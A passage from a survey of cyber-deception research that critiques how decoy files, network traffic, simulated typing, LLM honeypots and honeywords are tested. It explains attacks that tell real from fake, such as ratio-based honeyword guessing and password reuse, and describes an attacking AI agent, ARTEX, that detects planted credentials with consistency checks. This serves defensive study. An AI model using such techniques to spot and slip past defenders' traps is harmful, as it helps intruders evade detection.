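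The 15 minutes are the result of a calculation, which Stolfo, Voris and Ben Salem (2014), in *Active Authentication*, set out when they presented what appears to be the same study. The 160 people were ordinary users, whom the researchers observed for about a week each, and only 22 people played thieves. The system checks the user's behaviour every three minutes, which makes 800 checks in a 40-hour week. At a setting strict enough to allow one false alarm in 800 checks, each check catches a thief 51.46 percent of the time. A thief then gets through five checks in a row with probability

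(1 − 0.5146)^5 ≈ 0.027

This is below 5 percent, and four checks would not have been enough. But the formula treats the checks as independent, like coin tosses. A thief who behaves enough like the owner to pass one check will probably pass the next one too. By the same formula, checking every minute would cut the detection time to five minutes, even though the thief's behaviour would be the same. The true share of thieves caught within 15 minutes could be well below 95 percent, and a better measure would be a count of how many of the 22 were caught in that time. The combined result also can't show how much of the detection was due to the decoys.

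### What a student can show about a thief

Ben Salem and Stolfo anticipated the objection that an innocent student can't act like a criminal. They cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed an authority's instructions against their own values. Milgram's results suggest that students will do as they are told, but a willing student may still search differently from a real thief.

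The questionnaires are more helpful. Eighty percent of the thieves said the scenario had affected how they worked, and 70 percent said they had acted very differently from normal. One had tried to hide the screen with his body. The students evidently took the task seriously and, like a real masquerader, had never seen the disk before, so their routes through the folders are probably a fair guide to how a computer-literate stranger in a hurry would browse.

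The students' choice of methods is a weaker guide to what real thieves would do. The students had no real debts and risked no prosecution, and a real thief might copy the whole disk to a USB drive and read it later, which would set off the alarm wherever the decoys were. Ben Salem based the 15-minute limit on a study in a real company, where malicious users worked in shorter bursts, but a thief logged in remotely at night could take longer and be more careful.

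The way the computer was prepared may also have made the decoys seem more effective than they would be in practice. Ben Salem reset the list of recently opened documents before each session so that every thief would see the same thing. Many thieves began with that list or the bookmarks, found nothing useful and moved on to the folders. On a computer in daily use, the list would lead to files the owner works with, and a thief who found enough there might never reach a decoy.

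*WiP* describes a role-play by Shabtai and colleagues in which students acted as bankers approving loans and could earn a larger commission by misusing the customers' data. Unlike Ben Salem's thieves, who were told to steal, the bankers had to decide whether to cheat. *Honey Sheets* (2016) used no actors and followed what happened to decoy spreadsheets leaked from cloud storage. Because people who receive a leaked spreadsheet don't have to look for it, their behaviour doesn't show which folder a defender should put a decoy in.

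## Tests of whether people and programs can tell decoys from real data

Ben Salem's thieves set off the alarm by opening a file, whether or not they believed its contents. A decoy that must keep working after someone reads it needs a different test, in which people who know that some of the material is fake try to pick it out. Bowen ran four such tests and called them Decoy Turing Tests, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. Two used network traffic and two used videos of someone working at a computer.

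### Real and generated network traffic

Bowen's software broadcasts decoy traffic on a wireless network to detect eavesdroppers. It takes recordings of genuine sessions, replaces the names, addresses and passwords with those of invented users, and changes the timing. An eavesdropper who tries one of the passwords sets off an alert.

For the test, volunteers at five computers spent about 15 minutes emailing one another, browsing the web and transferring files. The software used recordings of their traffic to generate traffic for five more computers that did not exist. Judges received the combined traffic from all ten computers, could analyse it with any tool, and labelled each computer real or decoy.

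The first panel had 15 judges, mostly researchers and graduate students in network security, who had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes on the task. They were right 49 percent of the time. The second panel was a network security class of 19 students who did the test as graded homework. Their written explanations suggest that they worked on it much longer, and they were right 55 percent of the time. Bowen reports that neither figure differs significantly from 50 percent.

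Although the class average looked like guessing, four of the students had found real flaws. The software had made up hardware addresses at random, and some belonged to obscure manufacturers. It also set the TCP window size, a field in the packet headers, incorrectly. If these four students labelled everything correctly, the other 15 averaged only 43 percent. The flaws were enough to fail the decoys under the 2009 definition. An attacker needs just one working method, and can put it into a program for others to use.

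A high score without a sound explanation is much weaker evidence that a judge can spot decoys. Across both panels, four judges scored seven out of ten using reasoning that turned out to be wrong, and guessing alone would produce about four scores of seven among 34 people.

Judges on the first panel tended to answer "decoy" when unsure. Bowen sees a benefit in this, because a thief who suspects everything may leave the real data alone too. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment based on a similar idea. In it, the defender changes the visible configuration of real machines as well as honeypots.

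### How many judgements it takes

The two panels gave 150 and 190 verdicts, too few to rule out a modest advantage for the judges. Suppose their true accuracy is 55 percent, and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The number of independent judgements needed is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 616

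or about 620. The value 1.645 sets the 5 percent risk of mistaking lucky guessing for skill, and 0.842 sets the 80 percent chance of noticing real skill. Because the formula squares the difference from 50 percent, small advantages are expensive to detect. An accuracy of 70 percent takes only 37 judgements and 60 percent takes 153, but 52 percent takes nearly 3,900.

With 190 judgements, the chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55 percent is about 39 percent. Even if the class's real advantage was exactly as large as it appeared, the test was more likely than not to find "no significant difference".

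The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, but a judge who spots a faulty header will get every decoy right, and one who misreads a clue may get them all wrong. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per judge and ρ is the correlation between one judge's verdicts. With ten verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the tester needs nearly 1,200 verdicts from about 120 people. Asking the same 19 students to label more computers would help much less than recruiting more students.

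An advantage of five percentage points hardly matters if touching a decoy sets off an alarm, since a thief who is wrong 45 percent of the time will soon touch one. But accuracy depends on the judges as well as the decoys. Volunteers who spent 15 minutes and scored near 50 percent give little indication of how well an expert would do with a week and the prospect of being paid for the result.

### BotSwindler and the videos

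The video tests evaluated BotSwindler, Bowen's system for catching malicious software that steals passwords. BotSwindler runs a suspect program inside a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software. It simulates a user from outside the virtual machine by sending keystrokes and mouse movements based on recordings of real people. The simulated user makes and corrects typing errors, edits documents and logs in to decoy accounts. If someone later uses one of those logins, it shows that the machine was infected.

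Twenty-five judges with a background in security watched ten videos, each less than a minute long. For each of five tasks, such as sending an email or logging in to a bank, one video showed a person and another showed BotSwindler. The judges were right 46 percent of the time, with individual scores from 0 to 90 percent. They disagreed about what the clues meant, with some thinking that using the Tab key to move around a form was a sign of a human and others a sign of a script.

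Someone guessing separately on ten videos would get them all wrong only once in 1,024 attempts, so the judge who scored zero may have seen a consistent difference and attached the labels the wrong way round. But a judge who assumed that each pair contained one real video would have made only five choices, and a guesser would get all five wrong once in 32 attempts. Among 25 judges, that would be unremarkable. If the judges generally made this assumption, the study's 250 verdicts contained far fewer than 250 separate decisions.

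In a second study, 20 judges saw only one video per task. Ten saw a random mixture, five saw only real videos and five saw only simulations. Overall, the judges were right 52 percent of the time, but the group with real videos scored 72 percent and the group with simulations scored 20 percent. The scores differ because both of these groups usually answered "real", for 72 percent of the real videos and 80 percent of the simulations. A judge who always answers "real" will score 100 percent on real videos and zero on simulations without any skill. The useful comparison is between how often judges call real items real and how often they call fakes real. Here the two rates differ by only two videos out of 25.

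Average accuracy near 50 percent can also combine fakes that people spot with fakes that they miss. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of 58.6 percent of false texts written by AI but only 44.6 percent of truthful ones.

Bowen then tested BotSwindler on real criminals. It ran for about 20 minutes on each of 116 samples of Zeus, a widely used kit for stealing passwords, using five decoy PayPal accounts and five decoy Gmail accounts. Five days of monitoring produced 13 PayPal alerts and one Gmail alert. A second run, with 59 new samples and real bank accounts whose balances the bank had frozen, produced three more alerts. The thieves clearly used the logins. But malware that copies whatever is entered in a login form can capture a password however it is typed, and without a cruder simulation for comparison, the tests can't show whether the human-like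 typing contributed.

### Classifiers, distances and entropy

Bowen argues that fooling people is far harder than fooling malware. That is plausible for anything that requires understanding what is on the screen, but a program can measure the gap between two keystrokes in milliseconds, which a judge watching a video can't do. The thesis therefore also applies statistical tests to the timing of the generated traffic and typing.

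In the traffic test, Bowen trained two classifiers on real sessions only, apparently to recognise the type of traffic, such as email or web browsing. A decision tree correctly classified 55.6 percent of real sessions and 56.9 percent of generated ones. A classifier based on Bayesian probability scored 55.2 and 47.3 percent. The programs could therefore recognise generated email as email about as well as they recognised real email. Unlike the judges' scores, these figures don't measure how well real sessions can be told from generated ones.

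The keystroke test has the same limitation. The training data came from 51 people who had each typed the same password 400 times, and the classifiers apparently learned to identify the typist. They were right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing, and did almost as well on simulated typing. BotSwindler evidently copies a person's rhythm closely. But an attacker would train a program on examples labelled "real" and "generated", and that program could still detect a simulation that passed this test.

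The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comes closer to what an attacker would do. It compares two sets of numbers by finding the largest difference between the shares of each set that fall below the same value. Bowen applied it to the gaps between packets, in batches of 50, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of real batches. The test flagged 6, 11 or 27 percent of the generated batches, depending on how coarsely the software had copied the real timing.

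The 6 percent detection rate is close to chance. Bowen stresses that even at the 27 percent rate, 73 percent of the fakes escaped, but an eavesdropper can collect more than one batch. An eavesdropper who collected ten independent batches from each computer and rejected any computer with two or more flags would catch 80 percent of the decoys and wrongly reject only 9 percent of the real computers. The weakness did not appear at a stricter threshold, which flagged 1 percent of real batches and fewer than 1 percent of fakes.

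Three programs that measure how much a typing sample differs from a user's normal pattern did little better. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, they caught 11, 10 and 3 percent of the simulated samples.

Bowen also compared entropy, which measures how unpredictable a set of values is:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of values that fall in category x. The generated traffic had slightly more entropy than the real traffic, and Bowen concludes that an attacker would gain nothing from the comparison. This is the weakest of the tests, because very different data can have the same entropy. A die that lands only on 1 or 2 has the same entropy as one that lands only on 5 or 6, but you can tell them apart with a single throw.

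### Making fake text read smoothly

Readers of a document look for different flaws. Karuna, Purohit and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Cohesion and Coherence of Fake Text to Improve Believability*, made fakes by deleting the most important sentence from a passage, so that a thief would miss the main point. A deletion can leave a pronoun that refers to nothing or a jump between ideas. Their program repairs the passage in three steps:

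1. It replaces a stranded pronoun in the next sentence with the noun it stood for.
2. It looks for nouns from the deleted sentence that now appear only once nearby, and replaces them with similar nouns from the surrounding text.
3. It matches vocabulary before and after the gap, for example by changing "methods" to "techniques" if the later text uses that word.

The test used 25 articles from a computing magazine. Twenty-five readers, recruited from university classes and a crowdsourcing website, saw 50 pairs of passages and chose the genuine one in each. They mistook the unrepaired fake for the original 44 percent of the time and the repaired one 57 percent of the time. Each figure comes from 625 answers, almost exactly the number in the calculation above, but those answers are not independent because the same 25 people judged the same 25 articles. It is safer to count by article: most readers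 chose the repaired fake for 19 of the 25, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

Karuna and colleagues call a fake perfectly believable if readers choose it at least half the time. Under the 2009 definition, the ideal is exactly half. If readers prefer the fake 57 percent of the time, they can perceive some difference between the two texts. A thief who knew about the repairs could then choose the rougher text and identify the genuine one 57 percent of the time. The genuine passages also came from other parts of the same articles, so some of the preference may be due to the passages rather than the repairs.

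Hu, Lin and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception*. Their program blanks out about a fifth of a document, concentrating on important phrases, and has a language model fill the gaps while penalising the original words. More than 40 computer science students then tried to find the original among three fakes. They succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing and 91 percent when the fakes came from a simple program that changes words at random. They needed less than four minutes on average for each set of four short texts.

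Hu and colleagues also point out that a fake with only a few changed words is hard to detect but protects nothing. They therefore had students rate how much of the important content differed in each fake. The students rated 61 percent of the program's fakes "moderate", which was the rating the researchers wanted.

The researchers left automatic detection to future work, and a simple program would probably beat the students. The blanks fall in different places in each fake, so most of the four versions keep the original wording at any given point. The program could line up the versions and pick the one that most often matches the others, without having to interpret the text.

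### Realism surveys since 2021

An Australian group announced in *Deception for Cyber Defence* that it was testing how realistic and enticing honeyfiles seemed to crowdsourced participants. Later papers by members of the group use computed scores instead. Nguyen, Liebowitz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Contextual Chart Generation for Cyber Deception* that a large study was difficult to design, partly because they could not recruit enough people who resembled hackers. Timmer, Liebowitz and colleagues (2024) used computed scores in *Honeyfile Camouflage* to measure how well fake file names blend in.

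Automated scores can miss errors that a reader would notice. Nguyen and colleagues generated charts for honeyfiles and measured how closely the words in each chart matched the surrounding text in meaning. One version of their system scored 0.833, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.787, but in a sample chart it labelled a data series "Age (g/m2)", although grams per square metre is not a unit of age. *PHANTOM* (2026) calculates the "human acceptance" of fake credentials with a formula that counts any credential with an overall score of at least 0.65 as fooling a human reviewer. Confirming that prediction would require tests with people.

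In *Using Large Language Models to Generate Authentic Multi-agent Knowledge Work Datasets*, Heim, Jilek and colleagues (2024) asked 29 participants to rate how realistic 20 generated and five real emails and meeting minutes were on a seven-point scale. Participants gave 53 percent of the generated documents and 74 percent of the real ones a score on the realistic side. Almost half of the generated documents did not get such a score, but neither did about a quarter of the real ones. If a score on the realistic side counted as a verdict of "real" and any other score as "fake", these participants would be right about 60 percent of the time in a test with equal numbers of generated and real documents.

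The comments are perhaps more useful than the scores. Participants complained most about generic content, missing detail, repetition, and invented names, addresses and phone numbers that looked wrong. They took spelling mistakes and incomplete sentences as signs of authenticity.

Letting judges abstain changes the chance rate. In *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a test set for software that reads documents, six volunteers saw one real page and one generated page and could pick the real one or abstain. They picked the real page 37.9 percent of the time, and 23.8 percent of the time for an older set. The paper describes both results as well below a coin toss, but the scores mean little without the number of wrong answers. A volunteer who abstained on 62 percent of the pairs and got the rest right would also score about 38 percent, despite being excellent at telling real pages from generated ones.

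### What programs can check and people cannot

A program may never check the part of a decoy that people find convincing. *SoK* (2025), a review of honeypots that use language models, notes that fluent text can't hide a machine's open ports, network signature or unnatural response times. A language model can also report that a command succeeded when nothing happened. An attacker can detect this by ordering the machine to send traffic to a computer they control and seeing that none arrives.

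People catch some of these faults by using a system rather than just looking at it. In *SBASH* (2025), nine people with a computing background each spent five minutes typing commands into a honeypot run by a language model. Their complaints included missing keyboard shortcuts and slow replies, which one of them thought could give the decoy away.

AI agents can test a decoy as well as read it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacking agent called ARTEX that encountered planted secrets in a series of trials. It recorded a planted value among its findings in 37 runs and reported the value as genuine in 30 of them. Its doubts came from consistency checks. In one run, it sent harmless control requests and found that the server returned the same block of credentials whenever a request resembled an attack. In another, it concluded that an administrator's password was a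 decoy because the login failed, but then reported a planted key from the same file as real.

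## Honeywords: decoy passwords and the flatness measure

A honeyword is a decoy password that a website stores beside a user's real one, so that a thief who steals the password file doesn't know which to use. Testing a stolen password by logging in with it, as ARTEX did, can set off an alarm on such a site. Passwords are short, and hundreds of millions have leaked, so researchers can estimate how often people choose each one. They can then work out the best possible attack and test it on millions of accounts, which is much harder to do for fake documents.

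### How the scheme works

A careful website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. A thief who copies the file of hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, noted that a single graphics card could make almost three billion guesses a second against one common hash function. A billion guesses were enough to recover 40 percent of passwords that were only required to be eight characters long.

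The thief can then log in as the user, and the site may not notice for years. Thieves stole 68 million passwords from Dropbox in 2012, but the company did not ask users to change them until the data surfaced in 2016 (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018, *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*).

Some administrators had already set up fake accounts to detect such thefts, but a thief may recognise an invented username. Juels and Rivest put decoys inside every real account instead:

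1. When a user sets a password, the site generates k − 1 honeywords, shuffles the real password in among them and stores the hashes of all k. Juels and Rivest recommend k = 20.
2. The site sends the position of the real password, a number from 1 to 20, to a separate, well-protected server called the honeychecker. The site keeps no copy of this number.
3. When someone tries to log in, the site hashes what they typed and looks for it in the user's list. If it isn't there, the site treats it as an ordinary wrong password.
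4. If it matches the seventh entry, say, the site asks the honeychecker whether 7 is correct. If it isn't, the honeychecker raises an alarm, because the user has never seen the honeywords and someone has probably stolen and cracked the file.

The honeychecker accepts only two commands, one to set a user's number and one to check it. It never handles a password, so someone who breaks into it alone can't log in to anything. If the honeychecker fails, the site can temporarily accept honeywords as valid passwords to avoid locking users out.

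The scheme assumes that the thief copies the file and leaves. A thief who stays on the server can record real passwords as users type them. The need for a second server is also a burden. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (Huang, Bauer and Reiter, 2023) describes Amnesia, a design that does without one. In Amnesia, a thief can log in with any entry on the list. The site detects the theft only when the real user later logs in with a different entry, which shows that one of the two must be a honeyword.

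### Flatness and the success-number

To measure how well a method hides the real password, Juels and Rivest imagine an attacker who sees all k entries and may guess once or decline to guess. A method is ε-flat if ε is the highest success rate any attacker who guesses can achieve. The lowest possible ε is 1/k, or 5 percent for a list of 20, and a method that reaches it is perfectly flat. With k = 2, this game is essentially the believability test that Bowen and colleagues defined for documents.

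Honeywords can be useful without being flat. Even if an attacker picks the real password 75 percent of the time, someone who tries ten accounts has a 6 percent chance (0.75^10) of avoiding every honeyword.

That calculation assumes that all accounts are equally hard to break into, but an attacker can start with the easiest. Imagine two sites with a million accounts each, where an attacker's first guess is right 10 percent of the time on average. On one site, the chance is 10 percent for every account. On the other, about 53,000 real passwords are obvious and the rest are perfectly hidden. An attacker could take over all 53,000 of those accounts without setting off an alarm, although both sites have the same flatness.

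Wang and colleagues therefore added a measure, the success-number. It counts how many real passwords an attacker finds before making a given number of logins with honeywords, if the attacker tries the most promising accounts first. If the decoys are perfect and k = 20, the attacker finds one real password for every 19 failures, so 10,000 failures would yield about 526 real passwords.

### The best attack

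Juels and Rivest also worked out how an attacker should choose. Let P(x) be the probability that a user picks x as a password, and Q(x) the probability that the generator produces x as a decoy. Suppose the list contains the entries w₁ to wₖ, and the generator draws each decoy independently. If wⱼ is the real password, then the user chose wⱼ and the generator produced all the others. The probability of this is proportional to

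P(wⱼ) × (the product of Q(wᵢ) over all the other entries)

which is the same as

[P(wⱼ) / Q(wⱼ)] × (the product of Q(wᵢ) over all k entries)

The second factor is the same whichever entry is real, so it cancels when the attacker compares them:

Pr[wⱼ is real] = [P(wⱼ) / Q(wⱼ)] / Σ [P(wᵢ) / Q(wᵢ)]

The best guess is therefore the entry with the largest ratio of P to Q. Here is a list of four with invented probabilities:

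| Entry | P (human choice) | Q (decoy) | P/Q | Chance of being real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123456 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| sunny81 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 3 | 75% |
| tiger22 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 10% |
| mar7tolp | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 2.5% |

People choose "123456" far more often than any other entry, but this generator produces it even more often, so it is probably a decoy. The best guess for the real password is "sunny81", which is 33 times rarer than "123456" among users and even rarer among decoys.

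The generator can defeat this attack only by producing every password exactly as often as people choose it. All the ratios are then 1, and the attacker can only guess at random. The worst case is a password the generator never produces, because Q is then zero and the entry must be real. Juels and Rivest give the example "NewtonSaid:F=ma", which a physicist might choose but a program would almost never generate.

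### Ways of making honeywords

The simplest method, called tweaking, replaces the last few characters of the real password with random ones of the same type. For example, it might turn "BG+7y45" into "BG+7q03" and "BG+7m55". The method is perfectly flat if users choose their endings at random, but many don't. If a list contains "57\*flavors", "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz", anyone can see which one a person chose.

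A system can also generate honeywords from a statistical model of leaked passwords. One version keeps the structure of the real password and replaces its parts, so that "mice3blind" becomes "gold5rings". A Markov model builds a password one character at a time, choosing each based on the few before it. A grammar model picks a structure, such as four letters, a symbol and three digits, and then fills in each part separately. Juels and Rivest preferred a hybrid that generates a few passwords from a model and then tweaks each one.

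Their "take-a-tail" method lets the site choose part of the real password. A user who proposes "RedEye2" might have to add the digits 413, making "RedEye2413". The honeywords also begin with "RedEye2" but end in other random digits. The site chooses the real tail the same way as the fake ones, so the method is perfectly flat no matter what the attacker knows about the user.

The drawback is that users must remember a different tail for every account. *A New Storage Optimized Honeyword Generation Approach for Enhancing Security and Usability* (Chakraborty and Mondal, 2015) proposes letting users choose one three-character string and use it for every account. The site stores only the distances between those characters on a scrambled circle of 36 letters and digits, and the honeychecker stores the first character. A thief who steals the site's file can work out 36 possible strings, so a random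 guess triggers the alarm 35 times out of 36. But if a user chooses a string like "abc", it would stand out among 35 random ones. Chakraborty and Mondal advise users to pick a random string, but people tend to be bad at choosing randomly.

### Tests on leaked passwords

Juels and Rivest argued for their methods but did not test them on real passwords. Wang and colleagues tested them in 2018 on 104 million passwords leaked from ten websites. They split each site's passwords in half, gave one half to the attacker to study, and generated 19 honeywords for every password in the other half.

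Their basic attacker chose the entry that was most popular in the first half. On average across the ten sites, its first guess was right 29 to 33 percent of the time against the four methods tested, compared with the expected 5 percent. More sophisticated estimates of popularity raised this to between 34 and 49 percent.

The basic attack uses P and ignores Q. It works because random edits rarely produce a popular password. At Dodonew, a Chinese shopping site, 1.44 percent of users had chosen "123456", but tweaking produced it as a honeyword for fewer than 0.006 percent of accounts. An attacker who sees "123456" on a list can be almost certain that it is the real password.

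The success-number results were even worse. Across 8.1 million Dodonew accounts, the attacker found at least 615,664 real passwords before the 10,000th wrong login, compared with the 526 expected with perfect decoys. That attacker had studied half of the same site's users, but one trained on a sample from RockYou, an English-language site, still found more than 640,000 using an improved version of the attack against tweaking.

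Honeywords from password models resisted attack better. With an attack based on the ratio, the attacker's first guess was right 17.6 percent of the time against a grammar model and 26.2 percent against a Markov model. Yet the attacker could enter 58,122 accounts protected by the grammar model before making a mistake. One likely reason is that a grammar model fills in the parts of a password independently, so it would underestimate how common a combination like "bond007" is, which is popular because its parts belong together.

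Flatness measured this way depends on which attack the researchers try. *Password Guessing-Based Legacy-UI Honeywords Generation Strategies for Achieving Flatness* reports that honeywords from PassGAN, a neural network trained to guess passwords, are "perfectly flat" against the attack that picks the most popular entry. This is weak evidence because, as Wang and colleagues had already explained, the attack doesn't suit decoys made by password models, which also produce popular passwords. In the list of four above, an attacker using it would choose "123456" and be wrong seven times out of eight.

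### Flatness and total variation distance

*An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) avoids this dependence by calculating how well the strongest possible attacker would do. This attacker knows P and Q exactly and always picks the entry with the highest ratio. The guess is right when the real password's ratio is higher than those of all k − 1 honeywords.

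They then relate the attacker's success rate to the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum covers every possible password. The distance is 0 if the generator matches human choices perfectly and 1 if it never produces anything a person would choose. Su and colleagues prove that flatness must lie between two limits:

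1/k + TV/k ≤ ε ≤ 1/k + TV

If the generator also produced the real password, all k entries would be statistically alike, and no attacker could pick the real one with probability above 1/k. Drawing the real password from P instead of Q can change the probability of any outcome by at most TV, so the upper limit on the success rate is 1/k + TV.

The lower limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker picks an entry at random, keeps it if P is greater than Q for that password, and otherwise switches to another entry at random. Let A be the set of passwords for which P is greater than Q. The attacker picks the real password and keeps it with probability P(A)/k, and picks a honeyword and switches to the real password with probability (1 − Q(A))/k. Since P(A) − Q(A) equals TV, the attack succeeds with probability (1 + TV)/k, and the best attack must do at least as well.

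With 20 entries and a distance of 0.1, the strongest attacker's first guess is therefore right between 5.5 and 15 percent of the time. The limits also mean that a site must closely copy the distribution of human passwords to make its honeywords nearly flat.

Su and colleagues tested how much data that takes. They trained a model on a real collection of passwords and treated that model as the true distribution. They drew a sample from it, trained a second model on the sample, and measured the distance between the two models. The simplest model repeats the passwords in its sample with the same frequencies. For a collection of 130,000 passwords from a Chinese rail ticket site, a sample of 100,000 left a distance of 0.43, and the strongest attacker would be right 47.5 percent of the time with k = 20. A sample of two million reduced the distance to 0.095 and the success rate to 8.2 percent. For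 a collection of five million passwords, getting the distance below 0.1 took between 10 and 50 million samples, depending on the type of model.

This many samples are necessary because most passwords are rare. A small sample misses many of them, and the simplest model never generates a password that wasn't in its sample. For this model and the grammar model, the distance shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving the distance takes about four times as much data.

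Real sites may need even more. In the experiment, the true distribution was always of a type that the second model could learn, but people don't choose passwords according to a grammar model. However, a real attacker also has to estimate P from leaked data and won't match the theoretical one. Su and colleagues also considered honeywords chosen uniformly at random, which need no data. They calculate that a list would need 175 entries to reduce the attacker's success rate to 20 percent.

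### Personal information and reused passwords

These calculations treat P as the same for everyone. An attacker who knows something about a user can do better, because people put their names and birthdays in their passwords. Wang and colleagues found such details in the passwords of 13 percent of users on a hackers' forum and 51 percent at Dodonew. When their attacker knew this information, its first-guess success rate rose to 57–68 percent.

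The ratio explains the increase. Suppose the attacker learns that the owner of the four-password list was born in 1981, which makes that person ten times more likely to have chosen "sunny81". Its ratio rises from 3 to 30, and its chance of being real rises from 75 to 97 percent. The generator did not use the birth year, so the ratios of the other entries do not rise.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *How to Attack and Generate Honeywords*, designed honeyword generators to resist attackers who know such details or the order in which users registered. According to Huang and colleagues, some versions learn how people vary their passwords from site to site, for example by adding a "z" to "bike123", and apply similar changes to the real password. Huang and colleagues say the methods worked well against the attackers they were designed to resist.

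Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, report that one of these generators limits the strongest attacker to a success rate of 8.7 percent. Their comparison shows the weakest attacker succeeding 20 percent of the time, which makes little sense because a strong attacker could always use the weak one's method. Das and Kundu note that the figures for all but the strongest attacker are their own estimates. They also reverse the flatness scale, so that 1 is perfect.

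Huang and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who knows the same user's passwords at other sites. They assembled the passwords of 196 million users from 1.4 billion leaked pairs of email addresses and passwords. Almost half of these users had reused a password. They trained a neural network to predict whether two passwords belonged to the same person. Their attacker chose the list entry most similar to any of the user's known passwords.

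None of the 22 generators tested came close to 5 percent. Against the best one, which learned typical edits from a password-cracking program, the attacker chose correctly 54 percent of the time. For about 43 percent of accounts, a known password appeared on the list unchanged, usually because the user had reused it. If an attacker gets all of those right and has a 1 in 20 chance on the rest, the success rate is 46 percent. Most of the failure therefore comes from password reuse, which better decoys could do little about.

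The site might still detect the theft. An attacker who is right 54 percent of the time and tries accounts indiscriminately has a 0.2 percent chance of getting into ten in a row without entering a honeyword. A patient attacker would try only the accounts where a password they already know appears on the list, and with most generators would almost never set off the alarm that reveals the theft. Those accounts were already in danger, because the attacker could have tried the reused passwords without stealing the file.

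Juels and Rivest had foreseen two simpler problems with password reuse. If a user has the same password at two sites and a thief steals both password files, the real password is probably the only entry that appears on both of the user's lists. A thief with one list can also try its entries at another site, where the honeywords look like ordinary wrong passwords. The take-a-tail method helps with both problems because each site assigns a different tail.

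Password managers, which generate a random password for each site, prevent reuse but make honeywords easier to recognise. If an attacker knows that a user's other passwords all have 16 characters and no symbols, they can discard every entry that doesn't fit. Huang and colleagues found that honeywords were convincing only if they came from the same password generator with the same settings. The site has to infer those settings from one password, while the attacker may have several. A long random password is practically impossible to recover from a good hash, so this matters only if the attacker can recover the passwords another way, for instance because the site encrypted them and the attacker also stole the key.

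### False alarms and deliberate triggering

Some honeywords must resemble the real password to fool someone who knows the user's other passwords, but similar honeywords are easier to type by mistake. Chakraborty and Mondal give the example of a user whose password is "road8" and whose five honeywords differ only in the digit. If the user types a wrong digit, there is a 5 in 9 chance that it sets off an alarm. For passwords that end in three digits, Juels and Rivest suggest making all the endings differ from each other by multiples of 13, so that mistyping one digit or swapping two neighbouring digits can never turn one ending into another.

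People can also set off alarms deliberately. Someone who knows one real password, perhaps for their own account, can guess its honeywords to make it look as though a thief has stolen the site's password file. If the site tweaks two digits and stores 20 entries, each guess has a 19 percent chance of hitting a honeyword (19 of the 99 alternatives). With three digits the chance is about 2 percent, but someone who makes one guess on each of 100 accounts would still have about an 85 percent chance of setting off an alarm.

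Huang and colleagues gave an attacker who knew the real password 1,000 guesses per account. The attacker triggered a false alarm more than 27 percent of the time with every generator, and about 89 percent of the time with the one that hid passwords best. A site that locks accounts after a few failures would have fewer false alarms per account, although Huang and colleagues consider 1,000 guesses lenient.

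They also tried two remedies. The first raised the alarm only after someone entered several different honeywords for the same account, but the generators that then had almost no false alarms missed more than 81 percent of real attacks. The second stored 99 honeywords instead of 19, which lowered the best miss rate only from 54 to 47 percent and left every generator with a false alarm rate above 34 percent.

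If a site responds to a single honeyword login by making every user choose a new password, a vandal can disrupt the whole site with a few guesses. Wang and colleagues suggest locking an account after about three honeyword logins and treating 10,000 such logins across the site as a sign of theft. The higher threshold makes vandalism harder, but it gives a real thief time to take over hundreds of thousands of accounts. Juels and Rivest would use their hybrid method to ignore honeywords that are tweaks of the real password and react only to the others. If the site stores ten groups of ten passwords, a thief who picks at random still sets off an alarm 90 percent of the time.

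### Language models and deployment

A language model may recognise that part of a password is a name or a year and replace it with something equally plausible. *Targeted Honeyword Generation with Language Models* (Yu, 2022) proposes using existing language models for this, without further training, because earlier generators may fail when a password contains personal information. Huang and colleagues tested a generator by Yu and a colleague that splits a password into meaningful chunks and uses GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to produce similar ones. The attacker picked the real password 58 percent of the time, placing the generator fourth among the 22 tested. Newer models might produce better honeywords, but they would face the same problem when a user's exact password has already leaked elsewhere.

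According to Das and Kundu, no major authentication platform had adopted honeywords by 2025. One obstacle is that common login standards, such as OAuth2 and OpenID Connect, have no ready-made way to add a honeychecker, so each company would have to alter its own login system. Security teams also already have tools that flag unusual logins and procedures for using them. Das and Kundu add that few studies compare honeyword methods under the same realistic conditions, which makes it hard for a company to choose one.

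Researchers were still looking for better methods in 2026, including ways to have a program generate the real password and its honeywords by the same process. Juels and Rivest had already shown that a site can guarantee perfect flatness by generating all 20 entries and assigning one to the user at random. The user then has to remember a password they didn't choose, or use a password manager. But if the manager's passwords are long and random, a thief can't crack their hashes, so honeywords add little protection.

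## FORGE and WE-FORGE: fake technical documents made by replacing concepts

Honeywords hide a real password among decoys, and the same idea can protect the design of a drug or an engine. *FORGE* (Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues, 2019) proposes storing each important technical document beside a set of altered copies. V. S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist who worked on FORGE, described the aim to Scientific American as "Make it harder". A thief who steals one real design and N fakes, then builds from one at random, has a 1 in N + 1 chance of picking the real one. The thief could instead pay experts to read them all, and perhaps test a few designs that don't work.

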